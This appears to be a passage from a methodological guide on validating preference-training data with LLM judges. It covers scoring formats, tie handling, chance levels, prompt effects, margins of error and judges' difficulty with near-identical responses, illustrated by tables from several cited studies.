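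For preference data, the choice between pointwise and pairwise scoring should therefore depend on how the makers produced the responses. If the rejected response is a fluent answer to a slightly different question, it resembles the adversarial pairs, and pointwise scoring looks safer. If the responses share a style and differ a little in substance, pairwise comparison in both orders is more useful, though very close pairs are difficult to judge in either format.

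### When scores and comparisons disagree

The same judge can also give contradictory results in the two formats. *TrustJudge* measured this on 10,800 pairs of responses, using scores from 1 to 5 and comparisons in both orders. It counts a contradiction when the higher-scored response loses or ties the comparison, or when the scores tie but the comparison has a winner.

*TrustJudge* also looked for sets of verdicts that cannot all fit one ranking. In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In a second kind of violation, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie.

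For scores, the proposed remedy has the judge use a 100-point scale, then converts the expected score back to the original range. For comparisons, it adds up the probability of each outcome (win, tie or loss) across both orders of the responses and picks the outcome with the largest total. The table shows the percentages before and after the remedy.

| Judge | Pairs with a contradiction | Sets of five responses with a violation |
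|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7 → 29.2 | 54.7 → 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 → 23.8 | 37.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3 → 14.9 | 15.2 → 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 → 22.6 | 24.3 → 6.0 |

The rates in the right-hand column are higher than the rate for a single triple, because a set of five responses contains ten triples and counts if any of them has a violation. If violations were independent, a rate of 15.2% for sets would mean that less than 2% of triples had one. The rate for triples can be much higher with other prompts. When *TrustJudge* asked three judges about factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, 17% to 20% of triples had a violation before the remedy and 5% to 8% after it.

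Part of the improvement is automatic. Expected scores break most ties, and even breaking them at random would remove about half the contradictions in which two responses have tied scores but a direct comparison picks a winner. Likewise, a method that declares fewer ties has fewer that can conflict with one another. But the remedy also made comparisons somewhat more accurate. Agreement with human-checked verdicts rose from 72.1% to 78.9% for the smallest judge and from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama-3.1-70B, although this measure counts ties as errors, so having fewer ties also raises it.

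Violations that involve ties are often harmless. A judge may rate the middle response as tied with the chosen or the rejected one and still prefer the chosen response to the rejected one, which is compatible with the intended order. True cycles contradict that order, but they seem to be rare. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six judges on school texts and student essays and found cycles in 0.0% of triples for every judge.

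Even with the remedy, scores and comparisons contradicted each other on 15% of pairs for the best judge and 23% for GPT-4o. A judge's ordering rate for the same data can therefore change when researchers switch from scores to comparisons.

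## What does a comparison of score distributions show, and what does it hide?

A distribution test shows whether the chosen, middle and rejected levels differ on average, and by how much. But pooling the scores ignores which responses answered the same prompt, so the test can't show how often a chosen response scored higher than the rejected response to its own prompt.

### What to report for each level

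Very different sets of scores can have the same mean. A mean of 3 on a five-point scale can come from responses that all score 3, or from an even mix of 1s and 5s. If a middle level had an even mix of 1s and 5s, its recipe would be producing good answers to some prompts, bad answers to others, and none in between. Researchers should therefore report the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean, and show a histogram.

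The share of scores at each end of the scale also matters. If most chosen responses get a 5, the judge can't score them any higher, so any middle response that also gets a 5 will tie with them. Crowding at one end also shrinks the standard deviation, which can make a level look more uniform in quality than it is.

A separate histogram of the margins is needed to show how much they vary and how many are zero or negative. A triple has two margins between neighbouring levels, chosen minus middle and middle minus rejected, and one can be large while the other is close to zero. The mean margin adds no new information, because it equals the difference between the two levels' mean scores whenever every prompt has both responses.

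All these figures depend on the judge as well as the data. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), a paper on AI personalization, the rankings from five judges largely agreed, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.93. The scores themselves agreed much less, at 0.659 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. A mean of 4.2 for chosen responses is therefore hard to interpret without the same judge's scores for the other levels.

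Two statistics summarize how far apart a pair of levels is. The standardised mean difference is the difference between the means divided by the typical standard deviation within a level:

d = (mean of chosen − mean of rejected) / √((variance of chosen + variance of rejected) / 2)

The other statistic is the probability that a randomly drawn chosen response outscores a randomly drawn rejected one. The two may answer different prompts, and a tie counts as half. The probability is 50% if the two score distributions are identical and 100% if every chosen response outscores every rejected one. For bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, a d of 1 corresponds to 76%, and a d of 2 to 92%.

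The probability has the advantage of depending only on which scores are higher. Relabeling the top score on a judge's 1-to-5 scale as 10 would change d but not the probability.

### The same scores in different pairs

Here are two small invented datasets with the same chosen scores. Their rejected scores are also the same, but they belong to different prompts.

| Prompt | Chosen, both datasets | Rejected, dataset A | Rejected, dataset B |
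|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In dataset A, the chosen response wins by one point on every prompt. In dataset B, it wins by four points on prompt 1 and ties on the other three. All four prompts are in order in A, but only one is in B.

A distribution test cannot distinguish these datasets. In both, the mean chosen score is 3.5, the mean rejected score is 2.5, and d is 0.77. Of the 16 ways to combine a chosen score with a rejected one, the chosen score is higher in 10, equal in 3 and lower in 3, so the probability that it is higher is 72%, counting ties as half. The mean margin is also 1 in both. Only the spread of the margins differs, with a standard deviation of 0 in A and 2 in B.

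The distributions do set a minimum for the share of prompts in order. The chosen response that scored 5 would beat any of the four rejected ones, so at least one prompt in four must be in order however the scores are paired. In a larger dataset, each cut-off score gives a lower bound, which is the share of rejected scores at or below the cut-off minus the share of chosen scores at or below it. The largest of these bounds is the minimum. In the example, a cut-off of 4 gives 100% minus 75%, or 25%. The minimum is informative when two levels barely overlap, but these levels overlap so much that the share could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

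Pairing also affects how certain one can be that the levels differ. If an analyst treats the eight scores as unrelated, the one-point difference between the means has a standard error of 0.91, so chance could easily explain it. But in dataset A the margin is exactly one point for every prompt, and chance would be unlikely to produce such consistency in a larger dataset. The variance of the margins equals the variance of the chosen scores plus that of the rejected scores, minus twice their covariance. When the two scores rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, the covariance is positive, and the margins vary less than they would if the scores were unrelated.

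### Why hard and easy prompts make the levels overlap

The scores of the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt tend to rise and fall together because some prompts are harder than others. Say one prompt asks for a proof and another for a synonym of "happy". The chosen proof has a gap and scores 3, while the rejected proof scores 2. The chosen synonym scores 5, and the rejected one, which is slightly off in tone, scores 4. The chosen response scores higher than the rejected one for both prompts, but the rejected synonym still scores higher than the chosen proof.

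A simple model treats each score as a sum of three parts:

score = prompt effect + level effect + noise

The prompt effect is the same for every response to a prompt, and the level effect is the same for every response at a level. Noise covers everything else, including the judge's errors and real differences in quality that the level doesn't account for.

Suppose the level effects put chosen responses one point above rejected ones, and the prompt effects and noise are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.3. The scores within each level then have a standard deviation of 1.53, and a random chosen response outscores a random rejected one 68% of the time. But when both responses answer the same prompt, the prompt effect cancels out of the margin, and the chosen response scores higher 99% of the time.

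If we remove the prompt effects and raise the standard deviation of the noise to 1.53, the histograms for the two levels look exactly the same as before, but only 68% of prompts are in order. So a large overlap may mean that the dataset mixes hard and easy prompts, which is harmless, or that about a third of its pairs are in the wrong order.

To tell these apart, researchers can subtract each prompt's average score from the scores of its responses and compare the levels again. In dataset A, every chosen response has an adjusted score of +0.5 and every rejected response −0.5, so the overlap disappears. In dataset B, the adjusted scores are +2 and −2 for prompt 1 and 0 for all other prompts.

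The model is a simplification, because the gap between levels also varies from prompt to prompt. An inserted arithmetic error might lower the score by four points in a tax calculation and not at all in a travel story that mentions a price. On an easy prompt, both responses may also get the maximum score, even if one is better.

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) made a similar adjustment in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, the technical report on Apertus 1.5. They tested whether a judge's ratings for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following measured different things. Across responses from 30 models to 60,829 prompts, the correlations between the ratings were 0.75 to 0.85. When they subtracted the average for each prompt and the average for each model, the correlations fell to between 0.64 and 0.75. Part of the original agreement arose because hard prompts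 and weak models lower all four ratings together.

### Agreement across prompts and within them

Differences between prompts make a well-ordered dataset look worse in a distribution test. They can also make a judge look better than it is when researchers check its scores against reference scores. If both sets of scores are low on hard prompts and high on easy ones, they will correlate even if the judge cannot rank the responses to any single prompt.

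Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how large this difference can be. The paper is about best-of-n selection, in which a judge picks the best of several responses to a prompt. Checking preference data also requires the judge to rank responses to the same prompt.

The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public platform for comparing chatbots, with four responses to each. Two came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. The data already included a reference score for each response. Landesberg took these scores as given but described them as only a proxy for true quality.

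Across all responses, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation within prompts was only 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Much of the overall agreement was therefore about which prompts had good responses, and this doesn't help anyone choose between two responses to the same prompt.

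Ties made the ranking worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and it gave equal scores in 67% of comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The reference scores tied in only 16%. When neither set of scores tied, GPT-5 agreed with the reference on which response was better 67.6% of the time.

As a result, selecting by score was only slightly better than chance. Picking the highest-scoring of the four responses, with ties broken at random, found the best one for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random pick. It captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random selection, a figure Landesberg calls recovery.

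Correlations were also higher overall than within prompts for other judges. In a test of five judges on 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2, the best judge, had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts. Llama-3.3-70B, the worst, had correlations of 0.31 and 0.23. On a set of mathematics problems, where only 30% of the variance in the reference labels was between prompts, the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30.

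A small pilot may be more relevant to preference data made by sampling one model repeatedly, as Banerjee and colleagues did. The pilot used four responses from a single model to each of 24 prompts. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was only 2.2%. The sample is far too small for a reliable estimate, but responses from the same model are likely to be hard to rank.

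Rescaling the scores doesn't solve the problem. Landesberg adjusted the scores of all five judges to fit the reference scores better, without reversing the order of any two scores. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed.

### What pairwise judging recovered

Landesberg also tested whether GPT-5 could separate the tied responses when it saw them side by side. On the same 7,000 pairs, pairwise comparison did much better than pointwise scoring:

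| Measure | Pointwise scoring | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, a tie counting as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

On 3,662 of these pairs, the pointwise scores tied although the reference favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared the two responses directly, it named a winner in 97.9% of these cases and was right 78.5% of the time. So many ties in this experiment came from the scoring format, and GPT-5 could tell the responses apart. Its accuracy across the comparisons ranged from 66.3% for pairs with similar reference scores to 94.1% for pairs with widely different ones.

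The 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one response was deliberately bad. GPT-5 judged these almost perfectly, which raises the recovery figures somewhat. The advantage of pairwise comparison disappeared in a stricter test, where the judge compared every pair among four responses. Recovery with GPT-4.1-mini was 26.2% for pointwise scoring and 12.3% for pairwise comparison over 100 prompts. With GPT-5 it was 79.8% and 68.6%, but over only 40 prompts. GPT-5's pointwise recovery was also nearly four times as high on those 40 prompts as in the main experiment, so this test should be repeated with more prompts.

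The deliberately bad responses had an even larger effect when Landesberg added them to the main experiment. The overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though GPT-5 was no better at ranking the original four responses. Similarly, a very poor rejected level could make the scores in a three-level dataset look well separated overall, even if the judge could not distinguish chosen responses from middle ones. This is another reason to compute the statistics separately for each pair of neighbouring levels.

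### When selection creates the gap

The preference data for Apertus 1.5 shows almost no overlap between levels. Xu and colleagues had 24 models, ranging from 0.5 to 675 billion parameters, answer every prompt. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters then rated each response from 1 to 5 on the four aspects mentioned above, in four separate calls. The response's final score was the average of the four expected scores.

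Pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response to each prompt gave 245,898 pairs, with these scores:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.897 | 1.132 | 3.766 |
| Standard deviation | 0.354 | 0.385 | 0.503 |
| 5th percentile | 4.345 | 1.000 | 2.804 |
| Median | 4.998 | 1.003 | 3.974 |
| 95th percentile | 5.000 | 1.738 | 4.000 |

Scores cluster at both ends of the scale, with 86.5% of chosen responses scoring at least 4.9 and 96.7% of rejected ones scoring below 2. The standardised mean difference is about 10. Since 98.9% of rejected responses but only 1.0% of chosen ones score below 3, the chosen response would score higher in at least 97.9% of pairs, however the responses were paired.

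The selection rule would produce almost the same gap from random scores, so the gap can't show that the order is correct. If each prompt had 24 scores drawn uniformly at random between 1 and 5, the mean margin would be 3.68, which is 0.09 less than in the real data. The standardised mean difference would be about 24, more than twice the real figure, because the highest and lowest of 24 such scores vary little from prompt to prompt.

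The scores from before the selection are better evidence because larger models usually score higher than smaller ones from the same family, which would not happen if the scores were random. Averaged over all prompts, the 24 models score between 1.60 and 4.69. The three Ministral models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, average 2.54, 3.30 and 3.77.

Even these averages are poor predictors of how a model scores on a single prompt. The smallest Ministral model averaged 2.54 and Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 2.19, yet the Ministral model supplied 16.8% of the rejected responses and Qwen2.5-0.5B supplied 7.2%. The Ministral model must have done very badly on some prompts and fairly well on others.

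The ends of the distributions also help to find doubtful pairs. In 191 pairs, the rejected response scored at least 4.9. It was the lowest-scoring response to its prompt, so all the others scored at least as high, and the label may reflect a negligible difference. In 527 pairs, even the chosen response scored below 2, so every available response was poor by the judge's scores. Training on such a pair may teach the model to prefer one bad answer to another.

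Xu and colleagues also tested the judge's helpfulness ratings outside the Apertus pairs, on three benchmarks whose preference labels came from elsewhere. Its average accuracy was between 76% and 79%. On the hard part of one benchmark, which tests whether a judge can look past a response's style, accuracy fell to 67.9%. The Apertus pairs are probably easier to order than the benchmark pairs, since most combine the best and worst responses from 24 very unequal models. However, the judge was also one of those models and supplied 21.6% of the chosen responses, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that it favoured its own answers.

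## How is the share of correctly ordered samples measured, and what counts as a good result?

The ordering test compares scores within each prompt, which a distribution test can't do. The ordering rate it produces can vary widely for the same data, depending on how the test treats ties and how well the judge can tell the responses apart.

### Strict, weak and pairwise rates

A triple passes the strict test if the chosen response scores higher than the middle one and the middle one scores higher than the rejected one. The weak test also allows ties. The weak rate is therefore always at least as high as the strict rate, and the difference is the share of triples with ties but no reversals.

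Here are the results for 1,000 invented triples:

| Scores | Triples | Strict test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| chosen > middle > rejected | 700 | pass | pass |
| chosen = middle > rejected | 120 | fail | pass |
| chosen > middle = rejected | 60 | fail | pass |
| chosen = middle = rejected | 20 | fail | pass |
| middle > chosen > rejected | 60 | fail | fail |
| chosen > rejected > middle | 30 | fail | fail |
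| middle > rejected > chosen | 10 | fail | fail |

The strict rate is 70% and the weak rate is 90%. Neither shows which levels the judge failed to separate, so researchers should also report the results for each pair of levels:

| Pair | Right order | Tie | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and middle | 79% | 14% | 7% |
| Middle and rejected | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| Chosen and rejected | 97% | 2% | 1% |

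Most ordering errors are between the chosen and middle responses. Someone who needs only two levels could drop the middle response, and the judge would order the remaining pairs correctly 97% of the time. A training method that compares chosen with middle responses would rely on labels that the judge confirms only 79% of the time.

The pairwise rates limit the strict rate for the whole triple but don't determine it. For example, each neighbouring pair might be in the right order in 90% of triples. The full order then holds in 90% of triples if both pairs fail in the same ones, 80% if they always fail in different ones, and 81% if the failures are independent.

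When a paper gives only pairwise rates, the rate for chosen over rejected can narrow this range. If both neighbouring pairs fail, the chosen response scores no higher than the middle one, which scores no higher than the rejected one, so the chosen response can't beat the rejected one. If chosen beats rejected in 98% of triples, both neighbouring pairs can fail in at most 2%, and the full order holds in 80% to 82%.

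The strict rate doesn't determine the rate for each neighbouring pair. A strict rate of 80% could come from two pairs that are each correctly ordered in 90% of triples, or from one that is always correctly ordered and one that is correctly ordered in 80%. In the second case, the makers of the data have only one pair to fix.

### What chance alone would give

Three different scores can fall in six orders, only one of which is the intended order. A judge that assigns different scores at random therefore passes the strict test one time in six, or 16.7%.

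Ties lower the strict chance level and raise the weak one. If a judge picks three scores independently and evenly from a scale of 1 to 5, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 equally likely results. Three different scores can be chosen from five in ten ways, and only one ordering of each choice passes the strict test, so 10 of the 125 results pass, or 8%.

The weak test also allows ties. There are ten ways to choose two different scores, and each pair can pass in two ways, such as 5, 5, 3 or 5, 3, 3, which adds 20 results. Another five have three equal scores. Together with the ten passing results without ties, that makes 35 of the 125 possible results, or 28%.

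The number of scores that the judge uses therefore makes a large difference:

| Scores in use | Strict, by chance | Weak, by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 28.0% |
| 10 | 12.0% | 22.0% |
| 100 | 16.2% | 17.2% |

Real judges don't use their scales evenly, so the chance level is better calculated from their actual scores. Researchers can shuffle the three scores within each triple and run the test again. After shuffling, a triple with three different scores passes either test one time in six. A triple with exactly two equal scores passes the weak test one time in three, and a triple with three equal scores always passes it. For the 1,000 triples above, shuffling gives a chance level of 13% for the strict test and 21% for the weak one.

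Shuffling also exposes a judge that hardly distinguishes between responses. If a judge gives every response an 8, the weak rate is 100% both before and after shuffling, and the strict rate is zero.

A result can beat chance and still be poor, though. A strict rate of 30% on a few hundred triples is clearly better than random, but it means that 70% of the triples failed the test.

### How precise the rate is

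Researchers often score only a sample of the data, so the ordering rate has a margin of error. For a rate p measured on n triples, the usual 95% interval extends this far on either side:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 85% of 500 triples pass, the interval is about 3 points either way, from 82% to 88%. It would be 7 points either way with 100 triples and 1 point with 5,000. If two datasets score 85% and 88% on 500 triples each, the scores don't reliably show which is better, because the difference between them has a margin of about 4 points.

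The formula is unreliable near 100%. If all 500 triples pass, it gives a margin of error of zero, but a dataset with a true failure rate of 0.6% would produce a sample with no failures about one time in twenty.

n should be the number of independent prompts. The three pairwise results from one triple share the same responses, so 500 triples do not provide 1,500 independent observations. If many triples come from the same prompt or template, the real margin is also wider than the formula gives. One remedy is to resample whole prompts or templates many times with replacement, recalculate the rate for each resample, and measure how much it varies.

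The interval around the measured share accounts only for sampling error. If the judge has a consistent bias, scoring enough triples will produce a very narrow interval around the wrong value.

### What to do with ties

In UltraFeedback, 17.0% of pairs have identical scores, so the strict rate could be at most 83.0%, however good the labels were. The weak rate would be 17 points higher than the strict one. According to *TODO*, ties also make up 12.1% of a popular version of the dataset that has one chosen and one rejected response per prompt.

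One of these tied pairs answers a question about Ninette de Valois's profession. Both responses describe her as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet, and both scored 8.5. They differ in wording, and one adds a line stating its confidence in the answer. The dataset still labels the response with that line as the better one.

The strict test fails this pair, which seems right because the label implies a difference in quality that is hard to see. The weak test passes it, but would also pass it with the labels swapped, so a tie is no evidence that the order is correct. A tie is also only weak evidence that the order is wrong, because a judge with a coarse scale may give the same score to two responses that differ in quality. People also declare many ties, as they did in 29.4% of comparisons in a public set of Chatbot Arena conversations.

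A third option is to give a tied pair half a point. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, used this rule to compare 33 judge set-ups that differed in model, prompt or training. Workers had rated AI responses to tasks from occupations they had experience in, on a scale from 1 to 9. Lyu and Thompson took pairs of responses to the same task with different worker ratings, and gave a judge one point if its scores put the pair in the same order as the workers' ratings and nothing if they reversed it.

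They also reported coverage, the share of these pairs to which the judge gave two different scores. The half-point rule then amounts to:

accuracy with ties = coverage × accuracy on separated pairs + (1 − coverage) × 0.5

Agreement on the separated pairs can be misleading when coverage is low. Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly every response an 8 and separated only 5.1% of the pairs. It agreed with the workers on 63.1% of those, but counting each tie as half correct brings its accuracy to 0.051 × 0.631 + 0.949 × 0.5 = 0.507, practically the same as guessing.

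Leaving out ties can change which set-up looks better. When one fine-tuned judge scored responses one at a time, it separated about half the pairs and had an accuracy of 0.596 with ties counted. When it was given all the responses to a task together, along with a worked example, it separated 91.2% of pairs and had an accuracy of 0.658. For separated pairs alone, these figures imply an accuracy of roughly 69% for the first set-up and 67% for the second.

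The half-point rule also extends to triples. If we break ties at random, a triple with one tie and no reversal has a one-in-two chance of landing in the intended order, and a triple with three equal scores has a one-in-six chance. The 1,000 triples above then have an expected rate of 79%, between the strict 70% and the weak 90%. The chance level of this rate is always 16.7%, however many ties there are. But the rate doesn't show how many ties there were, so it can't replace the other two.

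### Right in both orders

If a judge's verdict changes when the two responses are swapped, researchers can count the pair as a failure instead of a tie. Consistent accuracy does this by counting a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both orders.

Consistent accuracy is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. A judge that always picks the first response has an ordinary accuracy of 50% but a consistent accuracy of zero. A judge that picks at random each time also has an ordinary accuracy of 50%, and its consistent accuracy is 25%.

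Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured consistent accuracy on pairs of answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, but only one had the correct final result. The table shows the percentages for three judges before any special training, on pairs written by weaker and stronger models for the same problems.

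| Judge | Weaker writers | Stronger writers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 27.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 | 29.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 40.8 | 38.0 |

These judges are small, and the problems are hard. The result is useful here because an answer key determined the order, so nearly all the labels must be right. If researchers had used Llama-3.1-8B to validate this data, they would have found about 30% of pairs in the intended order and might have thrown away a good dataset.

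When a judge has a consistent accuracy of 30%, the other 70% of pairs can include both pairs it got wrong twice and pairs on which its two verdicts conflicted. If the verdicts conflicted on 60% of pairs and were both wrong on 10%, ordinary accuracy would be 60%. If they conflicted on 10% and were both wrong on 60%, it would be 35%. Conflicts suggest that the judge can't tell the responses apart, whereas two wrong verdicts suggest either a bad label or a consistent mistake by the judge. Researchers should therefore report the shares of pairs that the judge got right twice, got wrong twice and gave conflicting verdicts on.

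For triples, the equivalent of consistent accuracy requires six correct verdicts, two for each pair of levels. A judge guessing at random would get all six right for one triple in 64, or about 1.6%.

### One set of ladders, several results

The "ladders" in *Incoherent Values?* show how much the result can depend on the test. They contain statements about possible states of the world, such as changes in the economy or in someone's finances, rather than chat responses. For each ladder, a language model started with one statement and wrote three worse and three better versions. Human reviewers then found 35 ladders that needed revision.

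GPT-5.5 checked the resulting 146 ladders in three ways. The first was the pairwise comparison with the 95% pass mark, which allowed up to two wrong verdicts out of 42. On this check, 123 ladders passed.

In the second test, GPT-5.5 saw all seven statements in shuffled order and ranked them. A ladder passed only if the ranking matched the intended order exactly, and 109 ladders (74.7%) passed. A random ranking would match once in 5,040 attempts. The average rank correlation was 0.973, equivalent to just over one reversed pair for each ladder that failed. A seven-level ladder can therefore fail a test of the full order because of a single swap between neighbours, which the first test allows.

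(The paper also lists 119 ladders as passing both the ranking test and the first test, which is impossible if only 109 passed the ranking test. The figure of 109 fits the stated percentage and the 37 ladders that the researchers dropped, so the 119 is probably an error.)

The third test checked whether each step up the ladder changed only the intended property. GPT-5.5 judged every step ten times, and a step counted as clean only if its verdicts were too one-sided to be chance, which in effect meant nine out of ten. Only 9 ladders had six clean steps, 22 had strong evidence of a fault, and the remaining 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ladders along with the clean ones, leaving 124 (84.9%). Requiring six clean steps would have left 6.2%. The rule for inconclusive cases can therefore affect the result here as much as the rule for ties does in an ordering test.

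One hundred ladders passed all three tests, and the researchers gave them to other models in two formats. When GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, compared two levels of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one 99.0% of the time. The researchers also had it compare each level with the same outside statement 20 times, and used the share of wins as that level's score. In this format, only 41.3% of the seven-level sequences had scores that never fell from one level to the next, even with ties allowed. The average across all the models was 59.5%.

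The paper interprets this gap as incoherence in the models' values. The gap also matters when checking preference data, because an order that looks almost perfect in direct comparison can fail often when each level is scored separately. Part of the gap arises because a sequence of seven levels has six adjacent pairs that can be out of order. Triples have only two, so their results should differ less between formats.

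### Why there is no pass mark

A reported rate mixes the quality of the labels with the quality of the judge. Let t be the share of pairs whose intended order is truly correct, and a the judge's accuracy on pairs of this kind. If there are no ties, and the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect labels, then:

ordering rate = t × a + (1 − t) × (1 − a)

The first part counts correct labels that the judge confirms. The second counts wrong labels that the judge confirms by mistake.

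| Labels that are correct | Rate with a judge that is 80% accurate | Rate with a judge that is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 95% |
| 90% | 74% | 86% |
| 80% | 68% | 77% |

With the weaker judge, even perfectly labeled data gets only 80%. Swapping t and a in the formula doesn't change the result, so a rate of 77% could mean that 80% of the labels are correct and the judge is 95% accurate, or that 95% of the labels are correct and the judge is 80% accurate.

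To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure the judge's accuracy on pairs whose order they know from another source, such as an answer key or careful human checks. The difference in quality within those pairs has to be about the same as in the dataset's pairs. A benchmark score is only a rough substitute, because benchmark pairs can be harder to order than the dataset's, as they probably were for the Apertus 1.5 judge.

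Human ratings can also be too noisy to serve as a reference. Among the judges that scored nearly all the responses in Lyu and Thompson's study, the best agreed with the workers on 65.8% of pairs. Each response had only one worker's rating, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was due to the judge's errors. The same study shows why a simple baseline is useful. A statistical model that used only which words each response contained, trained on about 36,600 other worker ratings, reached 64.3%, 1.5 percentage points below the judge.

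The ordering rate also doesn't measure how good the chosen responses are. Claude Opus 4.7 and the fine-tuned judge that scored responses one at a time ordered pairs with almost equal accuracy (0.595 and 0.596), but their average scores were 4.4 points apart on the nine-point scale. Workers scored 61.1% of the responses at 7 or more, meaning acceptable without edits, while Opus scored 3.0% that high and the fine-tuned judge about 90%. A filter that keeps only chosen responses above a fixed score would therefore keep almost all or almost none of them, depending on the judge.

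I would not trust a rule such as "above 85% is good" for these reasons. A rate is much easier to interpret if the researchers also report:

- the strict and weak rates, and the shares in the right order, tied and reversed for each pair of levels
- the number of triples, how the researchers sampled them, and the confidence interval
- the judge, its prompt and scale, and whether it scored responses separately or compared them in both orders
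- the chance level and the result of a simple baseline on the same triples
- the judge's accuracy on similar pairs with a known order
- any triples left out, including those for which the judge gave no readable score

Missing scores are easy to overlook. One judge in Lyu and Thompson's study produced usable scores for only 22.3% of the responses because of a technical problem. Its accuracy on those was 0.659, slightly higher than the best judge with nearly complete scores. Lyu and Thompson left it out of their comparisons between judges because the responses it scored may not have been typical.

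Researchers should also disclose how many judges and prompts they tried. If they test ten prompts on the same 500 triples and publish the highest rate, that rate is partly due to luck. They can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of triples and measuring the ordering rate on another.

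## Why do judges struggle with nearly identical responses, and what helps?

When two responses share almost all their wording, a judge has to find the difference between them and then decide whether it matters. Say a shopper asks if she can return a pair of shoes, and the shop takes returns within 30 days with a receipt. The chosen response is "You can return the shoes within 30 days if you have the receipt." Here are three possible rejected responses:

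| Rejected response | What changed | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "If you have the receipt, you can return the shoes within 30 days." | the word order | tie |
| "You can return the shoes within 90 days if you have the receipt." | one digit | chosen is better |
| "You can return the shoes within 30 days." | the condition is missing | chosen is better |

The response with the new word order is a paraphrase, so a tie is correct. The other two could leave the shopper with shoes she can't return, so a tie is an error for either of them. The amount of changed text doesn't distinguish these cases, since the paraphrase moves half the sentence and the wrong deadline changes a single character.

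If the judge scores all three pairs as ties, a strict ordering test records three failures. But only the paraphrase pair has a bad label. The other two pairs are labeled correctly, and the judge missed the difference between the responses.

### Pairs without a real difference

Paraphrases get into preference data when a model that should insert an error only rewords the answer. A similar problem occurs when the rejected response is correct. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, trained a language model on a set of documents and asked it questions about them. They used its answers as rejected responses and reference answers as chosen ones, which assumes the model's answers are wrong. A judge rated about two thirds of the rejected responses in one dataset and 85% in another as factually correct.

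One question asks how the last man on Earth reacts to seeing the Chrysler Building, and both responses pick the same multiple-choice option. Most of these pairs are not near-duplicates, because the responses differ in length and phrasing, but a judge that compares only the facts should call them ties.

The opposite mistake is to treat an edit as harmless when it changes the meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model to pad statements about scientific results without changing what they claimed. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", asserted something that the evidence didn't support. At least two of the three human annotators thought the claim had changed in 67.4% of the first 46 statements. Better instructions to the model didn't solve the problem, but a program that searched for such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%.

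Even then, the annotators disagreed about statements that only described a named thing more precisely. One thought 32 of 46 such additions changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. So for some pairs, competent readers don't agree on whether a tie is correct.

### How noise hides a small difference

Suppose a judge scores two responses separately, and each score equals the response's true quality plus a random, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. If one response is better by d points, the difference between the two scores averages d. Its standard deviation is s × √2, because both scores contain an error. The probability that the better response gets the higher score is therefore

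P = Φ(d / (s × √2))

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a certain value. If d equals s, the value in brackets is 0.71 and P is 76%.

Averaging several independent scores for each response reduces the noise. With n scores, the standard deviation of the average is s / √n, so four scores halve it and raise P from 76% to 92%. The table gives P for other gaps.

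| True gap | One score each | Average of 4 | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 s | 57% | 64% | 76% |
| 0.5 s | 64% | 76% | 92% |
| s | 76% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 2 s | 92% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

The row with no gap describes paraphrases. Repeating the judgment can't improve the result because neither response is better. If the scores never tie, about half of the pairs will pass a strict test by chance.

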